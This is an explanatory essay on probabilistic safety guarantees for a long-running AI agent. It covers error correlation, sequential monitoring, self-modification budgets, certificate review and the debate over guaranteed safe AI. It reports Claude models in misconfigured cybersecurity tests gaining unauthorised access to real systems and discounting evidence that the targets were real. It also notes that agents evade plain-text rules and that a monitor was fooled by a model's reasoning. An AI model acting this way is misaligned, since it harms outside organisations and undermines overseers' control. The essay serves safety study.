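- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made 568 forecasts each. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
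- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so all of them were wrong on 1.6%. If 15 models each failed independently on half of the questions, they would all be wrong on only 0.003%. The comparison also suggests that safety checks should not be combined by majority vote. Blocking an action when any check flags it misses fewer dangers but also blocks more harmless actions.

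These tests measured knowledge and forecasting, not how often two models would overlook the same dangerous command, but they are still a good reason not to multiply the models' miss rates. A short program that confirms that a backup exists is probably a better second check than another language model, because it shares fewer causes of failure with the first model. Even then, both checks fail if they read the same false log entry.

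### Watching the failure rate continuously

An owner who checks for problems often enough will get a false alarm. Testing each month's near misses separately at the 5% level, for example, gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed.

A test based on betting avoids this. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to compare versions of a system, and the same idea works for near misses. Suppose the owner believes the chance of a near miss is at most 1% per cycle and wants to know if it rises to 2%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each near miss doubles the gambler's money, and each cycle without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%.

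If the chance really is at most 1%, whatever happened before, the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The owner can therefore check the total every hour and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the agent runs. If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm sounds after about five weeks on average.

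A long quiet period makes this test slow to react. After a year at the 1% rate, the gambler will typically have less than a trillionth of a dollar, and winning back the loss at a 2% rate takes nearly ten months. The owner can instead start a new gambler every month and let all of them play until the end of the year. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, each of the 12 gamblers has to reach $240. The gambler who starts when the rate rises will reach $240 in about two months.

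### Updates and self-modification

The owner of a long-running agent will probably replace its model several times. Which evidence survives depends on what that evidence describes.

| Change | Evidence that can still hold | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How the environment responds to each action, and any shield that assumes the worst permitted choices | Failure rates, clean operating records, and chains fitted to the old model's behaviour |
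| New tool | Measurements of the old tools, if the new one doesn't affect them | The new tool's possible outcomes, the shield, and the risk of combining the tools |
| New environment | Proofs about a program, if their assumptions still hold | Nearly everything measured in the old environment |

Each new set of evidence brings another chance of a false bound. If the owner wants a total error allowance δ to cover every version, one way to divide it is to give version k

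> δ_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to δ over an endless series of versions. With δ = 5%, the first version gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The smaller shares add a manageable amount of testing. The records agent needed 298 failure-free agent-years at 95% confidence, while the first version needs 367 and the tenth needs 766. Restarting the test for each version adds far more. Twelve monthly versions would need about 7,800 agent-years in total, so an owner who updates often should rely on a shield or a deletion program that stays the same across versions.

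Wu and colleagues apply the same schedule to systems that modify themselves. The system proposes a change, freezes the new version and compares it with the current one on fresh data. It adopts the change only if the new version passes a test with error rate δ_k. Each attempt uses up its δ_k even if the change is rejected, and a restart must not set k back to 1. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ.

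In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it adopted any change that looked good in a quick test, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the new rule, it never did, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that tested every change at the 5% level also prevented all such mistakes, with slightly fewer comparisons. In four further simulations, the shared allowance reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes.

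"Improvement" here means a higher average score, but a change could raise the average and still make a rare disaster more likely. The records agent's owner would therefore need a separate limit on irreversible harm. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model edit its *harness*, the software that gives it instructions, tools and checks. The method accepts an edit if the success rate on test tasks doesn't fall, but a success rate measured on ordinary tasks can't detect a one-in-a-million hazard. The paper acknowledges that riskier edits need a stricter test.

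The agent also must not be able to change whatever evaluates its edits. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of allowances already used beyond the system's reach. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends the same separation, because agents easily get around plain-text rules during long runs. It also lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying agents as an open problem.

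A fixed lifetime allowance also eventually limits progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each new test is capped, the system will adopt only a finite number of changes. Collecting stronger evidence as the shares of the allowance shrink can avoid this. Resetting the allowance also lets the system adopt changes again, but the original lifetime guarantee no longer applies.

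## Judging whether a claimed guarantee holds

A supplier offers the owner of the records agent a new version, with this claim:

> The agent loses records at most once in a million cycles, with 95% confidence. It passed 3 million test cycles without a loss, and a machine-checked proof shows that its deletion program never removes a file without a backup.

The claim is invented. It appears to meet the owner's limit of 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle, and it is supported by test data and a proof.

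### The review, in order

A reviewer can check such a claim in seven steps:

1. **Unsafe set.** List the outcomes that nobody can reverse, and check that the claim counts all of them as failures.
2. **Horizon and unit.** Find out what the supplier counts as a cycle, and how many the agent will run in the period the owner cares about.
3. **Assumptions.** Write down everything that has to be true for the number to hold, and ask for evidence of each item.
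4. **Data.** Check that the tests used the present version under realistic conditions and would have detected a failure.
5. **Arithmetic.** Recalculate the bound from the raw counts and convert it to the owner's horizon.
6. **Proof.** Run the checker, then compare the theorem with the wording of the claim.
7. **Voiding conditions.** List the changes that would end the guarantee, and decide who will watch for them.

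The supplier's claim fails at the first step because the supplier counts a record as lost only if its file is missing from the archive. An agent that overwrites a file with blanks also destroys the record, but the tests show no loss because the file is still there. That is enough to reject the claim, but the supplier will want to know what else is wrong with it.

The supplier's "cycle" is a single tool call, and the agent makes about 20 an hour. A year therefore contains about 175,200 cycles, compared with 8,760 if a cycle were an hour, and one failure per million cycles gives a yearly risk of about 16%.

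The supplier also assumes that the hazard stays constant over months of work and that the backup service reports its own status correctly. There is no evidence for either, because every test began with a fresh copy of the agent and nobody compared the reports with the actual backups.

The test log shows that the agent lost a file after 1.2 million calls. The supplier repaired the fault, ran another 1.8 million calls without a loss, and added the two figures. Only the last 1.8 million calls tested the current version. They support an upper limit on the probability of a loss of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per call, or about 25% a year, and only for the kind of loss that the tests could detect. They amount to about ten agent-years of testing, but 298 are needed to show that the agent meets the owner's limit.

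The proof checker accepts the proof, but the theorem is weaker than the claim. It shows that the program deletes a file only after the backup service *reports* success, and that report doesn't mean a backup exists. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, warn against treating a tool's reply as evidence of what the tool did. In one of their tests, a language model made updates through software that couldn't check the effects. The model completed 410 of 428 tasks, but the software could certify none of them, because the replies were the same whether or not an update had gone through. The supplier's theorem also covers only the deletion program, but the agent overwrites files with a different tool.

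Finally, the supplier doesn't list the conditions that would void the guarantee. A new model, a new tool or a change to the backup service would invalidate some of the evidence, as described in the previous section.

The supplier could repair the claim by sending every change to a file through one program, which reads the backup itself before it allows the change. A proof about that program would cover every way the reviewer knows of that records could be lost, and the claim would depend much less on the test data.

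### Doubt about the assumptions

Suppose the supplier does this, and the new certificate limits the risk over a year to one in a million if its assumptions A hold. The reviewer is 99% sure that they do. The total risk is

> P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A)

The last step replaces two of the factors with 1, the highest value a probability can have. The limit is 0.0001% + 1%, or about 1%, and nearly all of it is doubt about the assumptions. Halving that doubt would roughly halve the limit, while a certificate a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. For a bound from test data, the limit before anyone collects the data is ε + δ + P(not A).

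*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same equation to criticise very low estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has calculated the chance if the argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

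A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers would still go unretracted, since journals retract only for serious errors that somebody notices.

Ord and colleagues separate three ways in which an argument can go wrong:

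- The background theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.
- The theory can be right but the model too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

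A proof checker mainly helps catch errors in the calculation. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 0.1% chance that the theory is wrong, a 2% chance that the model is wrong and a 0.01% chance that the calculation is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.9999, or 2.11%. Eliminating every calculation error would reduce it only to 2.10%.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence than it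 seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be left to observe it. Their corrected limit was still tiny, below 10⁻¹² per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the system is dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a later collider, the LHC. One physicist who analysed its safety spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so that figure can't be the total risk, however good the physics.

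A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so almost any correction will raise it. They add that even someone who gives their argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

A second argument can greatly reduce the doubt about the first, though never eliminate it, provided the two don't fail for the same reason. The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider uses several such arguments. Any black holes the collider produces should evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong, an argument based on their electric charge still applies. If that fails too, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

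For the records agent, the second layer could be a copy of the archive on a machine the agent can't reach.

Ord and colleagues also recommend independent recalculation, a "red team" that argues the system is dangerous, and a comparison of the model's predictions with smaller, more common accidents. The records agent's owner can make that comparison without waiting for a disaster. The Markov chain predicts that the backup will fail about once every 100 hours of normal running. If the logs show a failure every 30 hours, the chain is wrong, even if the agent has never lost a record.

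### Failures that nobody listed

A certificate's assumptions can fail at random during a run, or they can be wrong from the start. Zhong and Zhu give a limit for random failures. Let ε_t be the highest chance, given everything so far, that an assumption fails in cycle t. A sensor might give a false reading, for example. If the system can't leave the safe set while the assumptions hold, then

> P(leaving the safe set within N cycles) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

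By the union bound, if the backup service has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of giving a false report in any hour, false reports add less than 0.09 percentage points to the records agent's yearly risk.

The overwriting tool that the supplier forgot doesn't belong in this sum, because the agent may overwrite a file whenever a task seems to call for it, not just by rare accident, and every copy of the agent may do the same. Zhong and Zhu call an omitted failure mode a "specification failure" and say that it has no known probability until someone models it. They also warn against estimating ε_t from the frequency seen in one experiment.

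A reviewer who finds such an omission should therefore reject the certificate until the supplier corrects the model, instead of adding a small allowance for error. Omissions that nobody has found yet belong in P(not A). This probability is counted once, however many cycles the agent runs, but a longer run gives an omitted failure more chances to cause harm.

Zhong and Zhu showed how easily an agent can step outside a guarantee's assumptions. They ran a language model for 450 episodes under each of four sets of conditions. In 22 episodes of each set (4.9%), the model proposed something outside the range that the analysis allowed for. The other 428 had no safety violations, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 22. At that rate, an agent doing 30 independent tasks would have a 78% chance of stepping outside the guarantee's assumptions at least once. This wouldn't necessarily cause harm, but the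 guarantee would no longer rule it out.

### A test environment that was not isolated

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers by giving them practice targets in an isolated environment. As long as the isolation holds, even a reckless model can't damage anyone else's systems.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic described a fourth in September. In all four, the model's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A reviewer should treat such an instruction as an assumption and ask for a test showing that the environment can't reach the internet.

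One outside partner built all the environments used in the four cases, which comprised seven runs. A calculation that treated each environment's isolation as an independent safeguard would have left out this common cause. Anthropic distinguishes these cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs with internet access, including the fourth case, so a failure count based on that search would have been too low. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

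In Ord and colleagues' equation, the risk also depends on what happens after an assumption fails. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

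If isolation had a 1% chance of failing, and these rates applied outside the simulation, the chance of harm would be 0.8% for the older model and 0.3% for the newer ones. Better behaviour would reduce the risk, but testers would still need to secure the environment. Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulated results to the real world.

Anthropic had not anticipated the problem in its earlier tests, which never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. One kind of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. That monitor was therefore not an independent safeguard.

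### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a general approach to AI safety based on quantitative guarantees. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The records agent's Markov chain, unsafe set and certificate are a very small example.

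Supporters argue that ordinary testing won't be enough against capable adversaries, who will look for the cases that testers missed. They also point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI can search for the proof as long as people can trust the small program that checks it.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. For example, NASA engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but no proof covered the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

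Dickson also thinks the most serious harms are too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, the world model would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise considers such modelling far beyond present science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

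One reader replied to Dickson that the proposal for DNA synthesis was much narrower, because proving that a machine can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for the listed pathogens, but the specification problem remains, because a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass every check.

Dickson also treats the proposals as promises of zero failures, and finds even an estimated failure rate of 1% much less interesting. But a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of failure, and a sound limit of 1% a year is what the records agent's owner needs. Dickson's objection to the world model still applies, because any doubt about the model adds to that limit.

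Since then, supporters have concentrated on problems that are easier to model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme under Dalrymple to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that such AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explained that the programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

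Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million from that strand to tools for modelling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to be modelled is mostly software.

Supporters have good evidence from HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The remaining obstacle was the work of writing proofs, which grew rapidly with the size of the system. AI has since greatly reduced that work, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help prove theorems, but did not expect major help with modelling and specification before superintelligence.

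The results up to 2026 don't refute Dickson on modelling. The largest system that Badings and colleagues certified with a neural network had four state variables, and Baheri and Wei's language models chose among six tools. HACMS protected a helicopter's software from attackers, which doesn't prove that the helicopter would fly safely. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs get easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

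Dickson's last objection is that buyers can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine or remote chatbot they are using. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the programme's open challenges. Cryptographic methods might let a supplier show that the proof matches the system without revealing private code, but Ammann says they still need adapting to systems of this size. Even a proof that matches the system would not protect against harms that nobody can specify. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and no proof about a chatbot's code can determine who will see the picture or what they will believe.
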